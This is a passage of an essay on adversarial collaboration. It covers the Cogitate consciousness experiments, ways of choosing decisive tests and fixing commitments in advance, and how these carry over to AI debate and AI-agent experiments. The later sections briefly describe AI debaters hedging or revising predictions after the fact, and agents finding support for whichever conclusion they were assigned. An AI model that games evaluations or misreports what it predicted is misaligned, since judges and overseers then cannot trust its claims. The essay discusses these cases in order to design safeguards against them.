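The team posted its first preregistration in 2019 and had just begun collecting data when the pandemic closed laboratories in early 2020. It published the protocol in February 2023 and presented the results at a conference in New York that June. At the conference, Koch conceded a 1998 bet with the philosopher David Chalmers, who had wagered that science would not locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch gave Chalmers a bottle of Madeira (*Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*, Nautilus, 2025). The full report, *Adversarial testing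 of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* on 30 April 2025 after several rounds of peer review.

### The design

Participants watched a sequence of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front, the left or the right. Participants responded only to a few rare targets, such as one particular face. For some analyses the researchers focused on images irrelevant to the current task, because brain activity during those images was less likely to reflect the task.

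All the images were easy to see, which made it harder for a theorist to blame a failed prediction on a weak signal. Theorists can do so in many experiments on consciousness because the images are faint or brief and people sometimes miss them.

The team used three recording methods with different strengths:

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), with 120 participants, shows fairly precisely where activity occurs but is slow.
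- Magnetoencephalography (MEG), with 102 participants, measures the brain's magnetic fields. It has excellent timing but locates activity less precisely.
- Intracranial recording, with 34 participants, uses electrodes that surgeons had already implanted in people with epilepsy. It is precise in both time and place, but only where a patient happens to have electrodes.

Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data, and at least two laboratories used each method. The separation between proponents and experimenters was not quite complete, since ARC-COGITATE lists Boly as both a proponent of integrated information theory and a leader of the Wisconsin site. That site was one of those that made intracranial recordings, though other people collected the data there.

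The researchers also had to choose among many possible ways of analysing the recordings. They made those choices using about a third of the usable fMRI and MEG data (35 and 32 people), preregistered them, and then ran the analyses on the remaining 73 and 65 people. A method that worked only because of quirks in the first group would probably fail in the second. They could not do this with the intracranial data, because patients with electrodes implanted in their brains are rare. Some of the study's most striking results come from those recordings and therefore lack this safeguard.

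Before seeing the results, the two sides and the neutral team agreed on three predictions for each theory and on what findings would count as passing each test.

### Where the brain represents what a person sees

The researchers trained a computer program to identify what a person was looking at from their brain activity. If the program does this better than chance using activity from one area, that area contains information about the image. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would contain information about both the kind of image and its orientation, because participants were conscious of both.

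The theory met half of this requirement. In the intracranial recordings, the program distinguished faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using posterior activity and about 70 per cent using prefrontal activity, where chance is 50 per cent. For the direction a face was pointing, where chance is 33 per cent, accuracy was about 95 per cent using posterior activity, but prefrontal activity gave no reliable information. With MEG, accuracy for the prefrontal cortex was 35 per cent, and even that small margin above chance may have come from signal leaking in from the back of the brain.

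Failing to find information does not prove that none is there, so Ferrante and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no orientation information) / P(data | some orientation information).

The intracranial recordings were between 5.1 and 8.7 times as probable if the prefrontal activity contained no information about face direction as if it contained some, which is moderate evidence that the information really was missing.

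Integrated information theory did well here. The program was most accurate with posterior activity, and adding prefrontal activity did not improve its guesses. But the two sides had agreed that this prediction was not critical for integrated information theory, which concerns causes and effects within a system rather than what an outside observer can read from it. A bad result would therefore have counted less against the theory. The lack of improvement did not count against workspace theory either, because broadcasting information need not add new information.

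### How long the activity lasts

If integrated information theory is right, activity in the posterior cortex should continue for as long as a person sees an image. Workspace theory implies two short bursts of activity in the prefrontal cortex, one 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image appears and another after it disappears, when the blank screen becomes the new content of consciousness. Between the bursts, the brain could store information about the image without sustained activity.

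The analysis did not find the burst at the end. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. The same analysis found that pair at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect the pattern. A looser, exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode that responded both times, but after about 0.15 seconds, earlier than predicted.

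Integrated information theory passed the test of its prediction about duration, though on sparse evidence. Only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes, about 4 per cent, and eight of the 53 face-selective electrodes stayed active for as long as the image was visible. Information about whether the image was a face or an object lasted throughout, but information about which way a face pointed faded after half a second, even though the person could still see it. The theory still passed because the test required lasting information about only one feature. The MEG recordings did not support either theory's prediction about duration.

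### Which areas work together

The last prediction concerned synchronisation, in which the electrical rhythms of two brain areas keep a steady relation to each other. Integrated information theory required lasting synchronisation at fast rhythms, known as the gamma band, within the posterior cortex, between areas that respond to faces or objects and areas that handle the first stages of vision. Workspace theory required brief synchronisation between the face or object areas and the prefrontal cortex.

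The preregistered measure was pairwise phase consistency. Let θⱼ be how far one area's rhythm runs ahead of the other's in trial j. For N trials,

PPC = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ cos(θⱼ − θₖ),

where the sum covers every pair of trials j and k. If one rhythm is always ahead by the same amount, every cosine is 1 and so is the result. If the gap varies at random, the cosines cancel out and the result is close to zero.

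This measure supported neither theory. It showed some brief synchronisation at slower rhythms, mostly as a direct response to the image appearing. The researchers then tried a measure they had not preregistered, dynamic functional connectivity, which tracks whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together. In the intracranial recordings, it linked the prefrontal cortex to both the face and the object areas at the time workspace theory predicted. It also linked object areas to early visual areas, but only briefly, which went against integrated information theory.

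Pairwise phase consistency depends on the exact timing of rhythms, which is hard to estimate from noisy recordings, so it may have missed a real connection. That was a reason to try another measure, but trying a new measure after the first one fails gives researchers an extra chance of finding something by accident. If two independent measures each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 per cent. The fMRI data give only mixed support. They linked the face area to part of the prefrontal cortex, but also to early visual areas, as both theories predicted, and they showed no such link for objects.

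Ferrante and colleagues label the second measure exploratory, but later readers can easily overlook this. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) summarises the connectivity results as partly supporting workspace theory, without mentioning that the preregistered measure supported neither side.

| Prediction | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
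|---|---|---|
| Where the information is | Correct, but not critical for the theory | Correct for the kind of image, mostly wrong for orientation |
| How long activity lasts | Passed, though orientation information faded | Failed: no prefrontal burst when the image disappeared |
| Which areas synchronise (preregistered measure) | Failed | Failed |
| Which areas are connected (exploratory measure) | Brief connection where the theory required a lasting one | Consistent with the theory |

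### How each side read the results

The *Nature* paper does not declare a winner. The organisers expected people to interpret the same evidence differently, so they planned a discussion that would present the views of the neutral team and of each side. The neutral team thought the most direct problem for integrated information theory was the missing posterior synchronisation, and the biggest problem for workspace theory was the missing burst when an image disappeared. The team also asked whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything in consciousness or only some of it, such as general categories.

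Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised that two of their three predictions had held up. In their view, the results support the claim that posterior areas are enough for consciousness and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor broadcasting is necessary. They suggested that the predicted synchronisation might have been missed because the patients had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, or because it might occur at slower rhythms than they had predicted. They also objected that the team had departed from the preregistered rule for choosing electrodes and included some that did not stay active. The team had relaxed the rule because there were so few electrodes, and reported that restricting the analysis to active ones gave similar results.

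Supporters of workspace theory replied separately in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace…'* (Naccache, Sergent, Dehaene and colleagues, 2025). They stressed that several analyses had confirmed key predictions, including a short burst of activity after an image appears, however long the image stays on screen. They gave the predicted window as 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, wider than the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in the preregistered test. They also argued that an image's disappearance should trigger a burst only if the person notices it.

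Some of each side's predictions succeeded, but these successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants saw every image consciously and the researchers could not compare conscious with unconscious perception. Posterior activity that lasts as long as an image, or a prefrontal burst when the image appears, might also occur when a person is unaware of the image. Hirschhorn made this point to Middlebrooks and said that the failed predictions were more informative. If a theory requires some activity for consciousness, and people are conscious without that activity, this counts against the theory regardless of what happens in unconscious perception.

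### How a theory survives a failed prediction

A theory rarely implies an experimental result by itself. Researchers also need auxiliary assumptions, which are side assumptions about matters such as the brain area involved or what the equipment can detect. If a theory T and an assumption A together imply a prediction P, then a failed prediction shows only that T and A are not both true:

(T and A) → P, so not-P → (not-T or not-A).

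A supporter can always keep T and give up A. Philosophers call this difficulty the Duhem–Quine thesis.

The Cogitate study tested T only indirectly. Nobody can currently calculate Φ for a human brain or directly observe a global broadcast, so the team tested whether brain activity occurred where and when each theory's supporters expected it. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that supporters could change these expectations and keep the theory's mathematical or computational core. *Nautilus* makes a similar point, as does *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (2024), which notes that the predictions were new but quite peripheral to both theories.

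The two sides had not taken equal risks, either. According to the published protocol, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace…*, every conscious experience under workspace theory involves the network that includes the prefrontal cortex. It calls the location of consciousness at the back of the brain an "auxiliary prediction" of integrated information theory. Supporters of integrated information theory could therefore have given up that prediction with less damage to their theory.

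The dispute over the missing prefrontal burst shows how an auxiliary assumption can protect a theory. The protocol had already said that a burst should follow an image's disappearance "if this offset is consciously detected", so workspace supporters were not inventing a new condition when they argued that participants might not have noticed the images disappear. But this condition could not be checked, because participants never reported whether they had noticed. The neutral team found the defence hard to accept, because a face giving way to a blank screen is an obvious visual change. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test had confirmed that people were conscious of the images, including those irrelevant to the task. However, being conscious of an image is not quite the same as noticing it vanish, so the defence remains possible.

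Precommitment therefore fixed the prediction, but the prediction still depended on a condition that nobody could test. Supporters of integrated information theory could similarly blame a failed prediction on its assumptions, which were that causal links between neurons would appear as gamma-band synchronisation and that there were enough electrodes to detect it. AI debaters could do the same whenever a judge tests a consequence of a claim instead of the claim itself.

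Giving up an auxiliary assumption can be reasonable, because the assumption may be false. The neutral team followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged theories partly by whether they keep producing new, testable predictions. By that standard, a theory's supporters can reasonably blame a failed prediction on too few electrodes if they then accept a test with more.

### The quarrel over pseudoscience

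The public argument became much harsher than the debate within the collaboration. In September 2023, three months after the New York presentation, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that the experiment had tested predictions with little connection to the theory's central claims.

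The objection about central claims was sound, but it also applied to workspace theory. The Cogitate team had itself said that it could test only the brain mechanisms each theory proposed. The letter's case against integrated information theory in particular therefore had to rest on other grounds.

The argument continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Critics set out their case in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* Gibbons and colleagues report that one of their complaints is that nobody can compute Φ for a system as complex as the human brain. Tononi and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, which presents the dispute as a clash between two paradigms. In the Nautilus commentary, a neuroscientist considered the charge of pseudoscience unwarranted but also criticised the defence.

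The collaboration had no procedure for this kind of disagreement. Its members had agreed on what counted as a failed prediction, but researchers outside it had made no such agreement, and some of them disputed whether one of the theories deserved a test. There is also little sign that the leading disputants changed their minds. Ferrante told Middlebrooks that people rarely do after an adversarial collaboration, and that one project could not have been enough.

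Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that the test is also limited because other theories share some of the tested predictions. Some also require the prefrontal cortex to represent what a person sees, and others also place consciousness towards the back of the brain. A failed prediction therefore counts against every theory that shares it, and a successful one cannot show which of those theories is right.

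### Tests in monkeys and mice, and a second human experiment

The protocol by Gibbons and colleagues for monkeys and mice addresses several of these weaknesses. The researchers plan to record individual neurons and to interfere with the prefrontal cortex while an animal sees or hears something. They will silence it with light in mice, whose neurons they can make light-sensitive, and disrupt it with electrical stimulation in monkeys. This tests whether the prefrontal cortex is needed, whereas researchers could only observe its activity in the human study.

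The researchers will treat a Bayes factor above 10 as strong evidence for an effect and one below 1/10 as strong evidence against it. They will keep collecting data until the Bayes factor crosses one of these thresholds or they reach a fixed maximum number of sessions.

Workspace supporters no longer count a missing burst of activity when the stimulus disappears, which caused so much trouble in 2025, as a failure of their theory. According to the new protocol, the theory makes no "strong prediction about stimulus offset". Gibbons and colleagues still plan to look for the burst, and if neurons respond strongly on some trials and weakly on others, they will analyse the strong trials separately, because an animal may have missed the disappearance on the others. This lets them partly check a previously untested excuse for a missing burst, although sorting trials by response strength also makes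 a burst easier to find.

Workspace theory's prediction about duration also changed, though less obviously. In 2023, the theory did not require its network to stay active throughout a long experience, because the brain could store the information silently between bursts. In the 2026 protocol, the burst is followed by active, sustained maintenance for as long as the person or animal remains conscious of the image. This is closer to the rival theory's prediction, and leaves location as the main difference between the two theories.

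The new pass marks also allow both theories to succeed. Suppose a computer program identifies what a mouse is seeing with 90 per cent accuracy from activity in the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, and accuracy falls to 70 per cent when the researchers silence the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theory passes in mice if accuracy falls, and integrated information theory passes if accuracy stays above chance, which is 50 per cent for two possible images. With enough data, this result would satisfy both. Gibbons and colleagues do not expect a decisive verdict on either theory, and present the work as evidence about the brain that could support or challenge many theories.

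The Cogitate team has a second human experiment, which should fill the largest gap in the first by comparing conscious and unconscious perception directly. Its task draws attention away from some images, so that people sometimes see an image and sometimes miss an equally strong one. The theories disagree about why people miss images. According to workspace theory, high activity in the prefrontal and parietal areas just before an image appears should make people more likely to miss it, because the workspace is busy with something else. Integrated information theory instead implies that seeing the image depends on the state of the posterior areas, and that people should be more likely to see it when those areas are already excitable. The consortium's website lists preregistrations for the fMRI and MEG parts of this experiment, but no results.

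## Choosing a test and committing to its outcome in advance

Better planning could have prevented some of the trouble in the dispute over consciousness. Workspace supporters blamed a missing burst of activity on a condition that nobody had arranged to check, and under the new criteria for the mouse experiments, both theories can pass on the same result. Disputants can guard against both problems by choosing a test on which their views predict different results and writing down what each result will mean before they collect any data.

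### Finding a test that separates the two sides

Disputants usually start by looking for a crux, a question whose answer would change a disputant's mind about the main dispute. They must be able to answer it by observation, and they must expect different answers. Many promising questions fail because the disputants expect the same answer, as Hertwig and Kahneman found when they both expected a particular wording to remove the Linda error.

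Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, proves that a test on which both sides expect the same thing is useless, however carefully researchers run it. Suppose that a theory K and its rival H each give a probability to every possible result E₁, E₂ and so on, and let

δᵢ = P(Eᵢ | K) − P(Eᵢ | H).

The probabilities under each theory add up to 1, so these differences add up to 0. If one result is more probable under K, some other result must be more probable under H. A theory can therefore gain support from a test only if it could also have lost support. If both theories give the same probabilities, every δᵢ is 0 and no result favours either.

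INTREPID, another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, shows how hard it is to find a test that separates several theories. One of its experiments concerns the blind spot, the patch of each eye's field of view that falls where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no light receptors. Participants see two pairs of dots, one of which sometimes lies across the blind spot, and say which pair is closer together. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) lists what supporters of three theories expect and how confident they are.

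| Theory | Apparent distance across the blind spot | Confidence | Consistency of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Shorter | Medium | Lower |
| Neurorepresentationalism | Slightly shorter or unchanged | High | Lower or unchanged |
| Active inference | Unchanged | Medium | Lower |

Supporters of integrated information theory expect shorter distances because less visual cortex represents that region. The other two theories hold that the brain's internal model corrects for the gap, completely or almost completely. Apparent distance can therefore distinguish integrated information theory from active inference, but it is much less effective at distinguishing neurorepresentationalism from either. Supporters of neurorepresentationalism can be highly confident partly because they have ruled out only one of the three possible directions. The consistency of the judgements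 doesn't help distinguish the theories, since all three allow it to fall.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on another INTREPID experiment, explains why such overlaps are common. Theories of consciousness often try to explain different things, so an experiment tends to test one theory directly. Supporters of the others need auxiliary assumptions to make any prediction, which makes their predictions less confident. Looking for a test on which everyone can make a prediction may also push the disputants towards a side issue.

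### How much a test promises to reveal

Disputants with several possible tests can compare them by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that a test promises before anyone runs it. Let T stand for the true explanation and y for a possible result of test e. Then

EIG(e) = H(T) − Σ P(y | e) H(T | y, e),

where the sum covers every possible result and

H(T) = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t)

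measures uncertainty about which explanation is true. With two explanations, H is 1 bit when they are equally probable and 0 when one of them is certain. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* gives an equivalent definition, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between beliefs with and without the result. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, disagree about why a software patch made a program faster. A says the program's threads, which run side by side, now spend less time waiting for locks on shared data. B says the program now finds more of its data in a cache, a small, fast data store. The judge has no reason to prefer either explanation, so each starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and the uncertainty is 1 bit.

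One possible test is a cold-cache run, which starts with the cache empty. A gives a 0.9 chance that the speed-up will persist, and B gives 0.2, so the overall chance is 0.55. If the speed-up persists, A's probability rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82 per cent,

which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. If it disappears, A's probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 per cent, which leaves 0.50 bits. The expected information gain is

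1 − (0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50) ≈ 0.40 bits.

The other option is to run the program with more threads. A puts the chance that the speed-up will persist at 0.7, and B puts it at 0.6.

| Test | A's prediction | B's prediction | A's probability if the speed-up persists | A's probability if it disappears | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold cache | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% | 0.40 bits |
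| More threads | 0.7 | 0.6 | 54% | 43% | 0.01 bits |

The judge would need more than fifty independent runs with extra threads to learn as much as one cold-cache run promises.

Now suppose that the speed-up persists with a cold cache, and B says that it too had expected this, with a probability of 0.9. If the judge accepts this, the probability that A is right becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50 per cent, and the result favours neither side. If the speed-up had disappeared, B could have pointed to the 0.8 chance it gave to that result. But 0.9 and 0.8 add up to more than 1, so B could not have consistently predicted both. A written prediction makes B divide its confidence between the two results before it knows which one will occur.

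B can still hedge before the test. If the cold-cache run might go against it, B can give a 0.8 chance that the speed-up will persist, which cuts the expected information gain to about 0.01 bits and makes the test look pointless. But hedging also gains B less if the speed-up disappears, because B's probability then rises only to 67 per cent, instead of the 89 per cent its original prediction would have produced. The judge can also discourage hedging by scoring each debater on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, because a debater then gets its best average score by stating the probability it actually assigns.

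The calculation assumes that exactly one of the explanations is right. But a patch can both reduce waiting and improve caching, so the judge should add "both" as a third explanation with its own predictions. Leaving it out would make the cold-cache run seem more decisive than it is.

### What the disputants put in writing

B's 0.2 means little until A and B agree on a definition of "persists". If the program was 30 per cent faster after the patch and is 12 per cent faster with a cold cache, each could claim to have been right.

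The study of eye movements and memory shows how much detail an agreement may need. *Bayesian explorations in mathematical psychology* (Matzke, 2014) reports that, before testing anyone, the proponents and sceptics chose an impartial referee and agreed to test strongly right-handed people, in whom earlier studies had found the clearest effect. Participants saw 72 neutral words, spent 30 seconds either moving their eyes from side to side, moving them up and down, or looking at one spot, and then wrote down the words they remembered. Both sides agreed to exclude anyone who guessed the purpose of the study or recalled fewer than five words, and these rules later removed six people.

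The sceptics expected no effect, so the two sides had to decide what would count as evidence that there was none. They chose a Bayes factor, as the Cogitate team later did. They planned to test at least 20 people in each group and stop when the data were ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

They also checked that the experiment could detect an effect. In a second task, they easily reproduced the well-established finding that people recognise a word faster after a related one, such as "cat" after "dog". Responses averaged 494 milliseconds after related words and 527 after unrelated ones. The proponents therefore had less scope to blame a negative result on careless participants or faulty equipment.

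The disputants had agreed to test only whether side-to-side eye movements improve memory. The data were 15 times as probable if the movements did not improve memory as if they did. But people who had made the movements recalled only 10.9 words on average, compared with 15.3 for people who had kept their eyes still. Neither side had predicted that the movements would make memory worse. The agreed analysis counted this result as support for "no effect", although a conventional test in both directions would have found a significant difference. The conclusion that the movements did not help is sound, but the agreement had no category for harm. A list of possible results should include ones that nobody expects.

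The table shows how A and B could make a similar agreement. The details in the last column are only illustrations.

| What to fix | Eye-movement study | Dispute over the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Memory is the number of words recalled | "Persists" means that at least half the original speed-up remains |
| Predictions | More words recalled, or no difference | A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.2 |
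| Method | Three groups, with people assigned in order of arrival | 20 cold-cache runs with the patch and 20 without, on one machine |
| Exclusions | People who guessed the purpose or recalled fewer than five words | Runs that another program interrupted |
| When to stop | A Bayes factor above 10 or below 0.1 | After 40 valid runs |
| Meaning of a null result | A Bayes factor above 10 supports "no improvement" | If the timings vary too much to tell, the odds stay even |
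| Check that the test works | The word-recognition task | A measurement showing that the cache was empty |
| Publication | Submission to a journal whatever the result | A public log of every run |

### Adding up evidence from several tests

Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, would welcome joint experiments that are informative even if they aren't decisive. They argue that seeing a joint experiment as an attempt to refute a theory, as many researchers do, is too restrictive and has held adversarial collaboration back in neuroscience. They propose to score every theory on a common scale as the evidence accumulates.

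In their approach, researchers turn each theory into a statistical model m. A parameter θ might be how much shorter a distance seems across the blind spot. Before the experiment, the researchers write down a prior, p(θ | m), which says how probable each value of θ is if the theory is right. The model evidence is the probability of the data y under the model, averaged over this prior:

p(y | m) = ∫ p(y | θ, m) p(θ | m) dθ.

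The ratio of the evidence for two models is a Bayes factor. If the experiments are independent and the models stay fixed, the logarithms of the Bayes factors add up:

ln(final odds) = ln(starting odds) + ln BF₁ + ln BF₂ + …

In the dispute over the patch, a test result can change the odds without refuting either side. A speed-up that persists with a cold cache has a Bayes factor of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 in favour of A. If a second, independent test favoured B by a factor of 2, the odds on A would fall to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 per cent.

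This method also penalises vague predictions. Suppose supporters of one theory give a 0.9 chance to "no change", while supporters of another give 0.45 to "no change" and 0.45 to "slightly shorter". If the experiment finds no change, both groups can say they allowed for it, but the evidence favours the first theory by two to one. Corcoran and colleagues describe precise predictions as riskier bets that give a theory more support when they succeed.

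INTREPID plans to use this method when all its experiments are finished. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), written by the project's theorists and organisers, discusses how to combine different experiments and their replications into one measure of support for each theory.

Writing the priors will probably be the hardest step. Abbatecola and colleagues acknowledge that the theorists predicted the direction of the effects but not their size. Supporters of neurorepresentationalism define a "small" distortion as a modest one that is still statistically significant, but a distortion that is not significant with the planned 32 participants could easily be significant with 320. Supporters of integrated information theory did not say how large a distortion would have to be to matter. Someone will have to choose these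 sizes before the models can be compared, and the choice will affect the score.

Researchers can at least check how much the choice of prior matters. In the eye-movement study, Matzke and colleagues repeated the analysis with narrower and wider priors. The data favoured "no improvement" more strongly under wider priors, but did not favour an improvement under any prior they tried. Disputants could agree beforehand to run the same check and to treat a result as inconclusive if the side it favours depends on the prior.

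### What a success and a failure count for

A score for a whole theory also doesn't show which part of it the evidence supports. Chis-Ciure describes a "one-way evidential ratchet", in which supporters count a successful prediction as support for the whole theory but blame an auxiliary assumption for a failed one, so the theory's reputation can improve but never suffer.

His remedy is to let a successful prediction support only those parts of a theory that a failed prediction would have counted against. Before the experiment, the disputants list every possible result, including inconclusive ones. For each result, they write down how strong the evidence must be, what the result would count for and against, and what each side has agreed to change. Suppose A says that if the speed-up disappears, the only conclusion will be that the timing software is unreliable. A speed-up that persists can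 then support only the reliability of the software, not A's explanation of the speed-up.

Disputants can't decide what a failed prediction should count against by looking up how important it is to the theory. Chis-Ciure compares two assessments of integrated information theory's prediction about synchronised activity, which failed in the Cogitate study. One group mapped how the theory's claims depend on one another and ranked this as its most important prediction about the brain. An earlier paper called it peripheral because it relies on many auxiliary assumptions. Both assessments could be right.

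The proposal doesn't require a disputant to promise to abandon a theory, and a failure may count weakly against the theory's central claim and strongly against an auxiliary assumption. But the argument for the rule rests partly on fairness, because the proof about probabilities applies only when each side has stated a full set of them, and many theories of consciousness are too vague for that. In those cases, Chis-Ciure relies on the principle that a test bears on the same claims whatever its result. The principle is reasonable, but a disputant could reject it without making a mathematical error.

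### Automated adversarial collaboration

Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, built a system in which language models act as the disputants and expected information gain decides which experiment comes next. The dispute was about how people sort things into categories, and each language-model agent defended one of three established theories:

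- The generalized context model (GCM), in which people compare a new item with examples they remember.
- RULEX, in which people learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions.
- SUSTAIN, in which people group similar items into clusters and form new clusters when they need them.

A program-writing tool called GeCCo, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model, first turned each theory into working computer models. The system then found where the models' predictions differed, and the agents proposed experiments to bring out these differences. The system discarded badly formed proposals and chose the one with the highest expected information gain. After recording the predictions, it ran the experiment and updated the probability of each theory. The agents then interpreted the result and criticised their rivals, and they could revise their parameters and auxiliary claims before the next round.

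In the experiments, a computer model of one of the theories produced the answers in place of human participants, so the researchers knew which theory was right and could check whether the system found it. They also replaced between 0 and 40 per cent of the answers with random ones.

| Theory that produced the answers | No random answers | Some random answers | 40 per cent random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
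| GCM | Always identified | Always identified | Always identified |
| SUSTAIN | Always identified | Usually identified | Much less reliable |
| RULEX | Always identified | Rapidly less reliable, and not identified above 10 per cent | Not identified |

Noise makes every experiment less informative. If two theories give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for one of two possible answers, and 40 per cent of answers are random, the probabilities become 0.74 and 0.32. The expected information gain from one answer falls from 0.40 to 0.13 bits. Noise would explain a general decline, but not why RULEX did so much worse than GCM.

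Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that GeCCo is better at writing models in the style of GCM and SUSTAIN. With much noise, RULEX's margin became negative, which means that a false theory came out ahead of it. A fair procedure for choosing experiments can't make up for a poor statement of one side's case, and AI debate carries the same risk if one debater is worse at turning its position into predictions.

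The simulation is an early demonstration with important limits. One of the three theories was always true, but real people may not fit any of them. Chandramouli and colleagues also report no comparison with randomly chosen experiments, so their results do not show how much it helped to choose experiments by expected information gain. They plan to use a more realistic simulator of human behaviour next, and eventually real people.

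Agents can also look for weaknesses in a single claim. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) describes POPPER, an earlier system that designs a series of tests that might refute a hypothesis and combines the results in a way that limits false positives. In a comparison, it did about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But POPPER searches existing databases and can't make new measurements, so it can run the equivalent of a cold-cache test only if the data already contain one.

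### Preregistration for experiments with AI agents

AI agents can run so many analyses that they can find support for almost anything. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no such link. Both had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, and both succeeded.

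The first agent found that each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The second found a score 0.005 points higher (0.050 lower to 0.060 higher). These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second interval includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had reached its goal with an analysis too imprecise to detect the link. Agreeing beforehand on what would count as a null result, such as a narrow interval around zero, would have ruled this out.

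Experiments on AI systems have the same weakness. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for estimates to drift towards a number seen just before. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying details such as the model, the instructions, the question and the treatment of extreme answers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. A researcher could even pick three models that agreed and present them as evidence that the effect is general.

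Her template for preregistration asks researchers to record:

- the exact version of each model, its settings and any limits on its running time or output
- the full text of every prompt
- how they will treat refusals and malformed answers
- the version and instructions of any model that grades the answers
- all the models and prompts they will use to test whether a finding is general, with a promise to report every result
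- how many prompts and models they tried beforehand

The last item addresses an obvious way to cheat, which is to search privately for a version that works and preregister only that one. A dishonest researcher can still hide the search, but the template requires them to lie about it rather than just leave it out, and others may be able to expose the lie.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is necessary when experiments are cheap, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. This is a reply to some economists, who have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, since anyone can rerun it. Publishing the code lets others repeat the version that worked, but it doesn't show how many others the researcher tried.

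Research on people suggests that preregistration helps. Vaccaro cites findings that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as one would expect if their reporting is less selective. The comparison is not conclusive, because researchers who preregister may be more careful in other ways or test less likely hypotheses.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) shows how software can enforce a commitment. Zhang tested whether language models could work out the laws of unfamiliar physical worlds, such as one in which force equals mass times velocity. Before collecting data, he put his predictions, prompts, grading scripts and criteria for passing into one file for each world. He calculated the file's SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and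 marked that version in Git, a system that records every change to a set of files. An automatic check blocks any edit that makes the file stop matching its hash. To correct a mistake, Zhang has to publish a new, labelled version and leave the old one in place. His software also checks the model's version after every call and stops if the provider has changed it.

This makes a silent change difficult, but how difficult depends on who holds the record. Someone who controls a Git repository can rewrite its history, and nobody will notice if nobody else has a copy. Depositing the hash with an independent registry or the opposing side makes such a rewrite detectable. The lock also protects bad criteria as firmly as good ones, and it gives no information about drafts from before the file existed.

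### What a commitment binds when the debater can be rerun

Unlike a scientist who remembers signing a prediction, a new run of a language model has no record of what an earlier run predicted unless someone puts it in the prompt, and it may answer the same question differently. The commitment therefore has to be built into the procedure around the model. The judge calculates the new odds from the recorded probabilities, even if a later run of B contradicts them.

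The record also has to identify the debater by its version, prompt, settings and tools, and state how many runs produced the prediction. Otherwise the operator can choose among the debater's runs. Five yes-or-no questions have 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of answers, so an operator who privately registers all 32 can later present the one that was entirely correct. A single registry that shows every entry prevents this. The operator can also agree to run the debater 100 times and register the average, so that the prediction doesn't depend on one unusual answer.

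The judge can check a model's claim about what it had expected by running it again without the result, which is impossible with a person who has already seen it. If B claims after the cold-cache run that it had always expected the speed-up to persist, the judge can run the same version of B again without giving it the result and see whether it predicts that. The check works only if the prompt is the same and the model has not since trained on the result, so it can supplement the written prediction but not replace it.

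It may also be possible to collect excuses for an unwelcome result before the test is run. Kahneman had an explanation for why he and Treisman accepted tests of their theories and then rejected the results. Before an experiment, people reason forwards from their theory. They could reach the unwelcome result only by adding something to the theory, and this addition is hard to find, so they provisionally concede that the result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it and find the addition much more easily. Kahneman therefore expected people to go back on their commitments in good faith.

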